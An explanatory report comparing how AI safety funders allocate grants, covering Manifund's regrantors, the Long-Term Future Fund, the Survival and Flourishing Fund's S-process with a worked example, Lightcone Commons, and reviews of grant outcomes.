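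Regrantors also rely on people who have no regranting budget. Becker's view of Lyptus was, by Becker's own account, "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Larsen asked several trusted people and heard only good things before giving $40,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate take account of each other's likely choices. Both regrantors chose whom to ask, though, and could have ignored the answers.

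The evidence is mixed in the Forethought case. Nanda's grant seems to have come first, and the other four grants followed within the month, but none of the quoted reasons mentions it. Perez clearly had independent reasons for giving.

### Speed, local knowledge and the first $100,000

The argument for regranting depends on regrantors knowing things that a committee would struggle to find out. In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Robert Long's time. Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments but was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker found this hesitation "preposterous" and offered him the money, whereas a committee could have helped only if Long had thought of applying.

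Kidd has used local knowledge in a similar way. When a group in Sydney needed two months' rent for a shared AI safety office, Kidd wrote that Australia kept producing strong researchers. As a reason for doubt, Kidd added that the University of Sydney had no AI safety research group that Kidd knew of. Kidd paid the full amount because the request was small and urgent.

The value of such knowledge depends on who has it. In 2023 a commenter complained that the regrantors belonged to similar social circles and that none seemed to come from Africa or Latin America. Abramovitch replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. Weinberg, who helped build Manifund, was disappointed that there were so few regrantors from the UK, and agreed that people without connections in the San Francisco Bay Area found it harder to get money.

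Manifund argues for part-time regrantors on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This can be true even if the professional has better judgment, because it compares the part-time regrantor's best opportunities with the professional's worst.

The argument is plausible, but it also counts against large top-ups. If a regrantor's first $100,000 is good because it goes to people the regrantor already knows, the fourth $100,000 will probably go to less obvious choices or to well-known organizations. Nanda's biggest grant, made after the top-ups, went to Forethought, and Hobbhahn's leftover money went to Lightcone. These two examples are weak evidence that regrantors run out of little-known opportunities.

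Manifund would need evidence that good regrantors stay good as their budgets grow. Its plan for $5 million hedges between the two ideas by giving $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. That would leave up to $1 million for top-ups and other expenses.

Regranting may not save expert time. If 13 regrantors each spent the recommended five hours a month over the 15 months of the 2025 cycle, they spent 975 hours on $2 million of grants, or about half an hour per $1,000. The LTFF's staff spent roughly a third of an hour per $1,000 in the year to March 2023, including time on rejections. The advantage of regranting is that regrantors can consider opportunities as they arise, while LTFF applications waited in a queue.

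### When one enthusiast is enough

Under the LTFF's rule of averaging scores, colleagues' low scores could block a project that one manager loved. Regrantors can't block each other's grants this way, which exposes the program to the unilateralist's curse, a problem that made the LTFF cautious about risky projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 13 regrantors look at a harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 49%. If a committee of three with the same error rate decided by majority vote, the chance would be 0.7%.

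By the same arithmetic, an excellent project that most people misunderstand has a better chance with regrantors. If each person has a 20% chance of seeing its merits, the chance that at least one of the 13 funds it is about 95%, compared with 10% for the committee. Both results assume that everyone looks at the project and judges it independently, which exaggerates the difference. But if regranting funds more of the strange good projects, it will also fund more of the strange bad ones, unless Manifund rejects those in its final check.

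In practice, other regrantors often fund the same project. Of the 20 projects that received the most money in the 2025 cycle, 12 had funding from at least two regrantors and eight from only one. Two regrantors funded the film, although the second, Chen, gave only $3,000.

Ozzie, a commenter who had been on the LTFF, told Chen in 2023 that he liked the practice of averaging votes and did his best grantmaking in a team. Chen replied that teamwork has drawbacks and that he would rather move fast on grants below about $20,000. He thought a vote definitely made sense above some threshold, and suggested $100,000. Manifund hasn't adopted such a rule. Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought and Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus were both above the threshold Chen suggested.

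### Conflicts of interest

The 2023 launch began with a dispute about Weinberg's budget. An anonymous commenter objected that a young person with no grantmaking experience, who was also the founder's girlfriend, had received $50,000 to give away. Chen, the founder, replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before, that they each had $50,000 so they could test the website by using it, and that he had told the main donor in advance.

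Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the budget. She defended the decision by saying that making real grants had led her to fix many small faults in the site, and that the money would otherwise have been sitting in a bank account.

Her second argument is weak, because the $50,000 could have funded another regrantor's budget. A week after the launch, Austin reported that Manifund had taken on two new regrantors and shortlisted four more, and was thinking about how to raise money for their budgets. The first argument is better, but several commenters thought that $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for a test. Chen disagreed, because $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's salary, or about one grant.

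Another commenter was not fully satisfied with Chen's answer but thought that only the donor was entitled to object. That seems right about the donor's money, but applicants also have an interest if personal ties affect who gets a budget.

Since then, regrantors have mostly dealt with conflicts by disclosing them. Mangla, who worked at the AI Futures Project, disclosed that it was working with Lightcone on new projects, and that this had made her think more highly of Lightcone and had "likely influenced" the $50,000 grant. Larsen, from the same organization, attached a note on conflicts to a $10,000 grant to Lightcone. At the LTFF in 2019, colleagues would have decided whether a manager with such a tie should withdraw from the vote. Manifund has no such vote, so a reader who thinks the tie is too close can only say so in the comments.

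Regrantors decide for themselves whether to limit their grants, and some do. Kidd once paid only part of a request for a study of the impact of AI safety organizations, to leave room for other donors and to reduce a conflict of interest. In the comment explaining that decision, he listed several projects that he advised, including AI Safety ANZ, the group that needed the Sydney office. He had funded the office request in full, though the sum was small and the need was urgent.

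Conflicts of interest will probably become more common as the program grows, because Manifund wants more of its grantees to become regrantors, as several did for 2025. Successful grantees understand the field well but also tend to know the applicants.

### Projects that others have turned down

A regrantor who finds an impressive unfunded project should ask why nobody has funded it. Perhaps nobody has seen it, or perhaps several funders looked closely and found a problem they can't discuss in public.

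The share of a regrantor's grants that go to good projects depends partly on whether another funder has chosen first. In a hypothetical pool of 100 projects, 30 are good. A committee funds 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, leaving 6 good and 63 bad. If a regrantor then funds 80% of the remaining good projects and 20% of the bad ones, only 28% of the regrantor's grants go to good projects. If the same regrantor had reviewed all 100 projects first, the figure would have been 63%.

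In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, listed real cases from the funder's side, with details changed. One academic proposed a seemingly new line of research, but a scientist in a neighboring field said it was common there. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and given no explanation. Other cases involved credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the rejected projects.

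Some donors had funded projects quickly because they were confident that the LTFF would fund them anyway, when in fact the LTFF had already rejected several of them.

A funder often can't warn others about its concerns, because they may include private information, and publishing them could be unkind, expose the funder to anger or discourage good applicants. However, Linch also gave an example in which caution would only have caused delay. While Linch was still looking into some minor concerns about an applicant, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks, and none of the concerns came true.

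A commenter who spoke for Manifund was willing to check with the LTFF more often, but doubted that Manifund should spend much on the problem. The commenter cited hits-based giving, in which one huge success outweighs 99 failures. Someone objected that a startup investor can lose only the investment, while a bad grant can do damage. For example, a combative person might do outreach badly, or someone with poor judgment might spread dangerous information.

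The commenter replied that this depends on how large and how common the harms are, and gave two examples of 100 projects each. In the first, one project is worth +1,000 and four are worth −100 each. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. The remaining projects in both are worth nothing. Funding every project gives a total of +600 in the first example and −1,000 in the second.

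Suppose a funder could add a check that prevents three quarters of the harm but loses 30% of the benefit. In the first case the total is still +600, so the check is a waste of effort. In the second the total rises from −1,000 to +650. The commenter's intuition was that the best projects are much better than the worst ones are bad, and that the best often look unpromising at first. How much checking is worthwhile depends on whether that is right, and no one in the exchange had data on it.

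Manifund's best protection against adverse selection is its preference for local grants, which a regrantor finds through personal contacts before other funders have heard of the project. Regrantors sometimes consider the problem explicitly. Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write blogs about AI, and argued that adverse selection didn't apply because the project had fallen through the cracks between existing funders. Adverse selection is harder to dismiss for Lightcone, since two of its supporters gave because other funders wouldn't. They say those funders are wrong or constrained. A regrantor who has worked closely with Lightcone may be in a good position to know, but is also more likely to be biased.

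### Regrantors who spend their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own to become regrantors. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some of them now have money to give away as well as knowledge of the field. Manifund offers to handle the agreements and payments, which are tedious when the recipient is an individual or a new group without charitable status.

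Manifund also arranges loans and investments for donors who want to support companies. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, lent $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch and invested $750,000 in two other organizations. If a loan is repaid or an investment sold, the money normally returns to the regrantor's account for new grants.

When the donor and the regrantor are the same person, Manifund no longer has to find a donor who trusts the regrantor's judgment. People have a stronger reason to be careful with their own money, but regrantors now qualify mainly by wealth rather than by track record.

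The researcher Leo Gao tested the model with grants of $10,000 each, mostly for alignment. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, Gao asked for help with the logistics and launched the program the same day. Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that would be "big if true", not incremental academic papers. After the first ten grants, Manifund said that Gao was still looking for more. A failed $10,000 grant loses little money, so a quick decision by one person is easier to defend than it is for a $200,000 grant.

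The Falcon Fund, by contrast, asks donors to give one regrantor a much larger budget. Abramovitch and Austin (2026) announced it in April in *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, with a target of $2 million. Abramovitch alone decides on grants of $25,000 to $150,000 for animal welfare, especially projects that prepare for the effects of advanced AI on animals, and aims to answer within a week. The post calls the fund a bet on his "taste and execution", citing his early support for several animal charities and for AI safety groups such as Apollo Research and Timaeus. It also says he has donated about $1.5 million, more than 60% of everything he has earned.

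Within an hour a reader objected to one item on the list, which said that Abramovitch had "nudged" a friend to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labor, and had offered its first investment. The reader pointed out that Mechanize denies that misaligned AI is a serious risk, and wouldn't have counted this as a success for AI safety. Abramovitch replied that the friend was already starting the company and that Chen had wanted the story in the post. Chen took responsibility for any errors, but still thought the story showed that Abramovitch could spot talent, and considered Mechanize good or at least neutral.

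The reader objected to the company's aims and did not discuss whether Abramovitch can spot talent. A company's success doesn't show that its aims are good, so even a regrantor with an excellent record of spotting talent is a good choice only for donors who agree with that person about how the talent should be used.

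## Programs that combine individual judgments by formula

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about a dozen evaluators first record how they would spend the money. The funders decide only at the end how much of it each evaluator will direct, and software then calculates the grants. A Manifund regrantor, by contrast, knows the size of their budget from the start.

SFF began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder in 2026. According to Manifund, that year's main round recommended 115 grants worth $63.13 million, mostly to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction.

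### How the S-process assigns each dollar

SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the software can show what would happen if the funders trusted different evaluators. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains, both the evaluators and the funder have to enter numbers. In outline, the process has four steps:

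1. For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the project already has. The curve normally falls as the project gets more.
2. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar. These curves divide the budget among them.
3. The evaluators take turns. On each turn, the software moves a small sum from one evaluator's share to the project where that evaluator's curve is now highest.
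4. This continues until the money runs out.

Evaluators read each other's notes, argue and revise their curves before the final run. In 2021, an evaluator set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. Each turn that year allocated $1,000.

### An example with two evaluators

Suppose a funder has $160,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $80,000. A lab, a course and a podcast have applied. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do in each successive $20,000 given to a project.

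| Evaluator and project | First $20,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, lab | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana, course | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana, podcast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, lab | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, course | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, podcast | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

If each turn moves $20,000 and Ana goes first, the software makes these choices:

| Turn | Evaluator | Project funded | Next best option |
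|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lab (10) | Course (7) |
| 2 | Ben | Podcast (9) | Course (6) |
| 3 | Ana | Lab (8) | Course (7) |
| 4 | Ben | Podcast (7) | Course (6) |
| 5 | Ana | Course (7) | Lab (5) |
| 6 | Ben | Course (5) | Podcast (4) |
| 7 | Ana | Lab (5) | Course (4) |
| 8 | Ben | Podcast (4) | Course (3) |

The lab and the podcast get $60,000 each, and the course gets $40,000. If Ana had spent her $80,000 alone, she would have given $40,000 each to the lab and the course. Because Ben paid for half of the course, she had another $20,000 for the lab.

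The result depends only on how each evaluator compares projects with one another. If Ana doubled all her numbers, the result would stay the same, so a generous scorer has no more influence than a strict one. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's fixed threshold, a manager who scored everything high would have helped every application they scored.

But the split depends heavily on how much the funder trusts Ana and Ben. If Ana directed $120,000 and took three turns for each of Ben's, the course would get $60,000 and the podcast only $40,000.

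An evaluator can also gain by lying. If Ana enters zeros for the course, Ben pays for all $40,000 of it, the lab gets $80,000 and the podcast drops to $40,000. This outcome is better by her real values. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator four times, accepts that people can game the system somewhat but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. A funder who noticed that Ana had praised the course in her notes but entered zeros for it could trust her with less money.

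### Enthusiasm counts for more than agreement

If the software had averaged Ana's and Ben's numbers and used the average to allocate the $160,000, the course would have received $60,000 and the podcast $40,000. Taking turns favors a project that one person loves over one that two people like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and warns that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

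Opponents also can't block a grant under this rule. If Ana thought the podcast was harmful and rated it −10, it would still get $60,000, because she wasn't giving it any money anyway. This happened in 2024, when the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute although two evaluators publicly disowned the grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, two strongly negative scores would almost certainly have stopped it.

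In 2024, SFF added a partial correction, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The twelve real evaluators worked in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness, none of which assigned any money to The Future Society. The simulated evaluator assigned it $97,000, presumably because several people thought it fairly good and nobody thought it among the best. Averaging gives generous scorers more influence again, unless the software first puts everyone's numbers on a common scale.

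The simulated evaluator directed 9% of the recommended money in 2024 and 16% in 2026, so the funders seem to value agreement more than they did in 2024.

### What the curves can and can't do

A score of 3.1 shows whether a project passes, but a curve also shows how much money it should get and how that amount would change with a larger budget. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund reran its 2025 allocation with either $5 million or $15 million more. METR would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, would have received $780,000 or $950,000, so the larger budget would have added only $170,000 to its funding.

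This is much more useful to a donor than the Long-Term Future Fund's fictional examples, because the organizations are real and a donor can give to them directly. A reader had asked the Long-Term Future Fund to publish something similar. But Tallinn had specified how far to trust each evaluator only up to the extra $5 million, so the results for the remaining $10 million depend on the assumption that the proportions would stay the same.

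The curves are still guesses. They have no natural unit, such as lives or a reduction in the chance of extinction. The software would divide the money even if every project were poor, though in 2021 evaluators could recommend holding money back for a later round.

People can also enter curves that don't match their views. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator named Zach describes a colleague whose 2026 curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after Zach objected. Someone who thought they might be that colleague commented that the limit had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the post.

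The shape of a curve can matter as much as its height. In 2021 the software drew a straight line by default, from the value of the first dollar down to zero. Suppose the first dollar to a project is worth 10 and money runs out when the best remaining use is worth 4. If the evaluator thinks the project could use up to $200,000, the project gets $120,000. If the applicant makes a plausible case for $400,000, it gets $240,000, even though the evaluator values the first dollar the same as before. An evaluator who notices this problem can fix it by bending the curve.

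### Speculation grants

The yearly round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is too slow for someone who needs rent money next month, so SFF also gives individuals budgets to spend immediately. This program started in 2022 with about 20 volunteers, who had $4 million between them, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* lists about 40 of these "speculators" with roughly $20 million by February 2025. Manifund puts the individual budgets at $400,000 to $500,000, several times the usual budget of a Manifund regrantor.

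Evaluators in the next S-process round value the speculators' grants, and the speculators' budgets rise or fall accordingly. This gives speculators feedback within months, but it measures whether evaluators agree with them, not necessarily whether the projects worked. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors had a similar incentive to choose projects that the fund's staff would like.

If the round recommends more than the speculator gave, the project receives the difference. In 2024 the AI Futures Project had a speculation grant of $190,000 and the round recommended $505,000, so the project was due another $315,000. If the round recommends less, the project keeps the speculation grant. A laboratory at the Australian National University had been promised $480,000 when the evaluators recommended $32,000.

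That grant accounts for more than half of the $850,000 by which speculators exceeded the 2024 recommendations. Speculators had given about $4.8 million to the organizations on the published list, so the evaluators later endorsed 82% of the money. The real share may be lower, because the list contains no organization that received a speculation grant but nothing from the round.

Speculators now also largely decide which applications are evaluated. A speculation grant is the only way to guarantee a place in the round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An applicant needs support from only one speculator, but will rarely reach the evaluators without it.

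### The strain of the 2026 round

SFF told its evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. Zach spent much more, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as much. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate each from 0 to 4 for further interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zach thinks they read no application in full, and wrote that evaluators often worked from AI-generated summaries.

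Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which operates the process, replied that evaluators needed to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the closer investigations. He confirmed that the number of applications had grown from about 120 in 2025 to about 200.

Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would spend 360 hours, or 1.8 hours per application, which is within the range estimated for the Long-Term Future Fund. The real figure is higher, because the speculators had already looked at most of these applications and many evaluators exceeded their 30 hours. But SFF's average grant in 2026 was about $550,000, roughly 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average, so SFF would have to spend many times 1.8 hours per application to match that fund's effort per dollar.

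Zach also complained about software that lost notes, a very long application form, and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. Ashkie found four cases in the edit log where the software had reverted or cut short one of Zach's notes. He defended the long form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless applications. He also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May.

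Even so, Zach guessed that SFF's decisions achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but was still positive about the process overall. Neither had any measured results to rely on, so their agreement is good evidence about the working conditions but much weaker evidence about the grants.

SFF had expected the main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, including $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track. It ended up distributing $31.22 million through that track, more than twice as much as through the Main Track. Applicants could not have predicted this from the formula, and the announced totals don't show why it happened. The funders set the evaluators' shares, so they probably found the Freedom Track's choices more convincing.

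People also intervened after the formula had produced its results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC can decline to process a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC at first gave evaluators the impression that this panel could veto grants. Ashkie later called this a miscommunication and took responsibility for it. He acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC did not go ahead with some of the grants they had recommended.

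SFC chose the panel from organizations it had funded or worked with. The panel members know the field, but some compete with the applicants for the same money. SFC doesn't show the evaluators the members' individual answers, so the evaluators can't check whether this competition influenced them.

In October, SFF also withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. A speculation grant had already gone out.

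### How Lightcone Commons changes the process

Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop SFF's software, launched a platform in July 2026 that opens the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes the evaluator's main task as writing a funding order. An evaluator might fund only project Alpha until another dollar there is no better than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either is no better than a dollar for Gamma, and so on. The funding order contains the same information that the software used in Ana and Ben's example, without any numbers for value.

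Funders write an order too, which can include both projects and evaluators, and they can bring their own evaluators. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust anyone should spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates before choosing evaluators. Picking projects directly would take more like 50 hours. Most funders will probably choose evaluators, which makes their main decision much like Manifund's choice of regrantors.

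When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000. Without such a rule, each funder has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

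Habryka dropped several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and a project doesn't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator in this program, plans to ignore most applications outside familiar subjects. This should save a lot of time, but an application that interests none of the evaluators may now get very little attention. Staff give every application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators see it, and a low rating could easily put off a busy evaluator.

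Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. If the first round distributes $45 million, evaluators could earn up to $900,000 in total, or an average of $60,000 each for the fifteen on the current list. The pay could attract people who wouldn't do this work for free. It also gives evaluators a reason to compete for funders' trust, but they earn no money if they conclude that no project is worth funding.

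No funder or evaluator can block someone else's grant, although Habryka can refuse to process one through Lightcone's legal entities. The funder could then pay the project directly.

### Direct grantors and the first round

Lightcone's version of a speculator is a direct grantor, who can make grants immediately from a budget that a funder provides. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor could therefore keep reusing the same money if the evaluators always supported their choices.

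Suppose instead that the evaluators support 70% of a grantor's spending. A budget of $100,000 then shrinks to $70,000 after one round and $49,000 after two. This rewards grantors who can predict the evaluators' choices and discourages unusual projects, which are the best reason for letting one person decide. Habryka encourages funders to offset this by repaying part of any grant the evaluators came close to supporting, and by giving more to grantors whose projects turn out very well.

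Habryka limited direct grants in the first round. He hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get some money within a week or two.

At the launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close, put in around $2 million. Two of its managers, Habryka and Caleb Parikh, were among the evaluators. The platform's estimate later rose to about $45 million, which would make the fund's share roughly 4%.

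Lightcone planned to announce recommendations around 23 October. On 1 November, Manifund couldn't find a list of grants or a final total. The only result it found was an announcement by Manifold Markets, a former Long-Term Future Fund grantee, that funders on the platform had together decided to give Manifold $275,000. Until Lightcone publishes more, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators mostly agreed, how much each of them directed, or where the closing fund's money went.

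Adding evaluators may also bring in less new information than expected. Mowshowitz evaluates for both SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, is another of Lightcone's fifteen evaluators. If several evaluators hear the same opinion of an applicant from a mutual friend, the formula will count it as several separate judgments.

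### A smaller experiment with public applications

In 2026 another new program, grantmaking.ai, held an open call for applications. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million, Manifund housed the project, and three Manifund regrantors, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were the first reviewers. The organizers wanted a public collection of AI safety projects that any donor could search.

The round closed in July with 581 applications. According to Manifund, the organizers screened out 143 and reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000. That is less than 6% of applications, compared with 19% at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and 2024. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. The organizers said in an August retrospective that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans. By November they had not announced a second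 round.

If a typical application took two hours to write, the 548 unsuccessful applicants spent about 1,100 hours applying, or more than half a working year. Some of that work may still be useful, because Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund into its first round.

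## How the grants turned out

Nobody has published a full account of what the Long-Term Future Fund's grants achieved. The most systematic attempt, by someone outside the fund, covers 23 early grants out of more than 820. Manifund has written more about its results, but mostly about its successes.

### A review of 23 early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked into grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged whether the project had achieved its purpose, or something similarly valuable. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

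| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%). He found this rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

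The grants with unknown outcomes matter because they were larger than the others, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000. Sempere first took a lack of search results as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two of his assessments and kept the rest private, partly to spare people whose projects had failed. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. His nine videos after the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and thought that even 30 cents would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which is hard to measure.

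The other is a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community center in Moscow. Matyuhin reported that the money had kept the center open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected, and wrote that the case for the center's impact was much the same as three years earlier. So a grant could meet expectations by keeping a plausible project running, even without new evidence that the project did good.

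The ratings also can't show how much good the grants did in total. One reader pointed out that the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact. Another wanted a separate category for extreme successes, since a hits-based funder cares mainly about those.

Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, which is probably the most useful finding for a fund manager. This supports the managers' habit of relying on past work. But people with a public record also tend to publish more, so a web search would favor them even if others had done equally good work in private. With only 17 rated grants, the pattern could also be partly luck.

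### The video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked for the game almost two years later and found it mentioned only on the fund's website. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator, in 2020 and had since abandoned it.

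The grant's primary evaluator replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They pointed out that money had been very plentiful in mid-2022, when the fund's bar was only 2.0, and that most early-stage software projects produce nothing. A colleague believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund had not paid in stages. For a similar grant, it would now try to tie payments to concrete results, though agreeing on those results could easily double the time an evaluation takes.

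One commenter distinguished between work that doesn't succeed and work that is never delivered, a difference that appeals to hits-based giving tend to obscure. Nobody can predict whether a game will become popular or research will lead anywhere, but a developer paid to make a game should nearly always produce one. If many such grants produced nothing, the fund probably had a problem with vetting.

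Fund staff also disagreed about whether a finished game would have been worth the money. One cited an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips. It reached more than 450,000 players in 11 days but, as far as this person knew, had persuaded nobody to work on AI safety. The primary evaluator knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. Both were judging a finished, popular game, so a complete record of what grantees produced would not have settled the disagreement.

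Nicolae picked this grant because it went to a company and not an individual, and reported finding numerous others, many of them worse, including grants to digital creators with barely any content and independent researchers with no published papers. But Nicolae did not list them, and any fund that makes hundreds of risky grants will have some embarrassing failures. Someone from the fund asked for the list, to compare it with the progress reports that grantees submit every six months.

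### The reviews the fund promised

Those progress reports would have been useful for a review. In 2019 a manager expected to check on past grants mainly when the same people applied again. That would have missed many of the failures, since people whose projects fail have less reason to reapply. In 2023 the fund said it expected to publish its fuller review, which would look at upskilling grants in particular, and hoped to share data within a few months.

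The fund apparently never published any such review. In the 2024 discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, a staff member wrote that the fund had commissioned some work but was "unhappy with the results". The staff member didn't say whether this meant that the evaluations were poor or that the grants looked bad, but thought a better attempt should be a priority for the next six months. EA Funds presented no review of results when it announced the fund's closure two years later.

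Lack of time was one reason. Another member of the fund said public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had fewer other responsibilities. A commenter suggested paying an outside evaluator 2% of the grant money. On the $9.1 million the fund granted in the year to March 2023, that would have been about $180,000, enough to pay at least one full-time evaluator.

Without a review, much of the public evidence about upskilling grants comes from recipients who chose to write about them, and people whose grants produced little are less likely to do so. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes how a software engineer with little or no experience of machine learning spent five months studying, which led to an invitation to do research at SERI MATS. Such a grant is supposed to achieve this, but SERI MATS was also one of the fund's grantees, so the invitation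 is not yet evidence of useful research.

The managers' own views of their best grants are not much firmer. When Asya Bergal announced in 2023 that she was stepping down as chair, she named several grants she considered great, including those to Miles, SERI MATS and Manifold Markets. But Zhang had by then become less sure about Manifold.

### Manifund's six successes

Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of its whole program. In 2026 it published six:

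| Recipient | From regrantors | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which won a $160 million grant |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested the welfare of the AI model Claude Opus 4 |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Built widely used interpretability tools |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Became the standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge |
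| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Built early tests for scheming and grew from eight people to about forty |

These are real achievements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Neuronpedia's software, for example, and Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the six entries account for about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting, and don't show how the rest turned out. Manifund asked Claude to rank all its regrants in hindsight, then chose the first five and the eighth.

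Other funders also supported several of these successes. The LTFF gave Bloom $50,000, twice as much as Manifund's regrantors did, and also supported Long's work on consciousness. Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, which is why Manifund considers this case less exciting than some others. If each funder takes full credit for a shared success, the total credit will be several times what the grantees achieved.

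The grant for the WMDP benchmark is weak evidence that regrantors can find good projects that others miss. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made that grant and later gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a magazine his own organization was starting. When Manifund questioned the magazine grant, Hendrycks said the WMDP grant was similar and would be a fairer example because it had had more time to show results.

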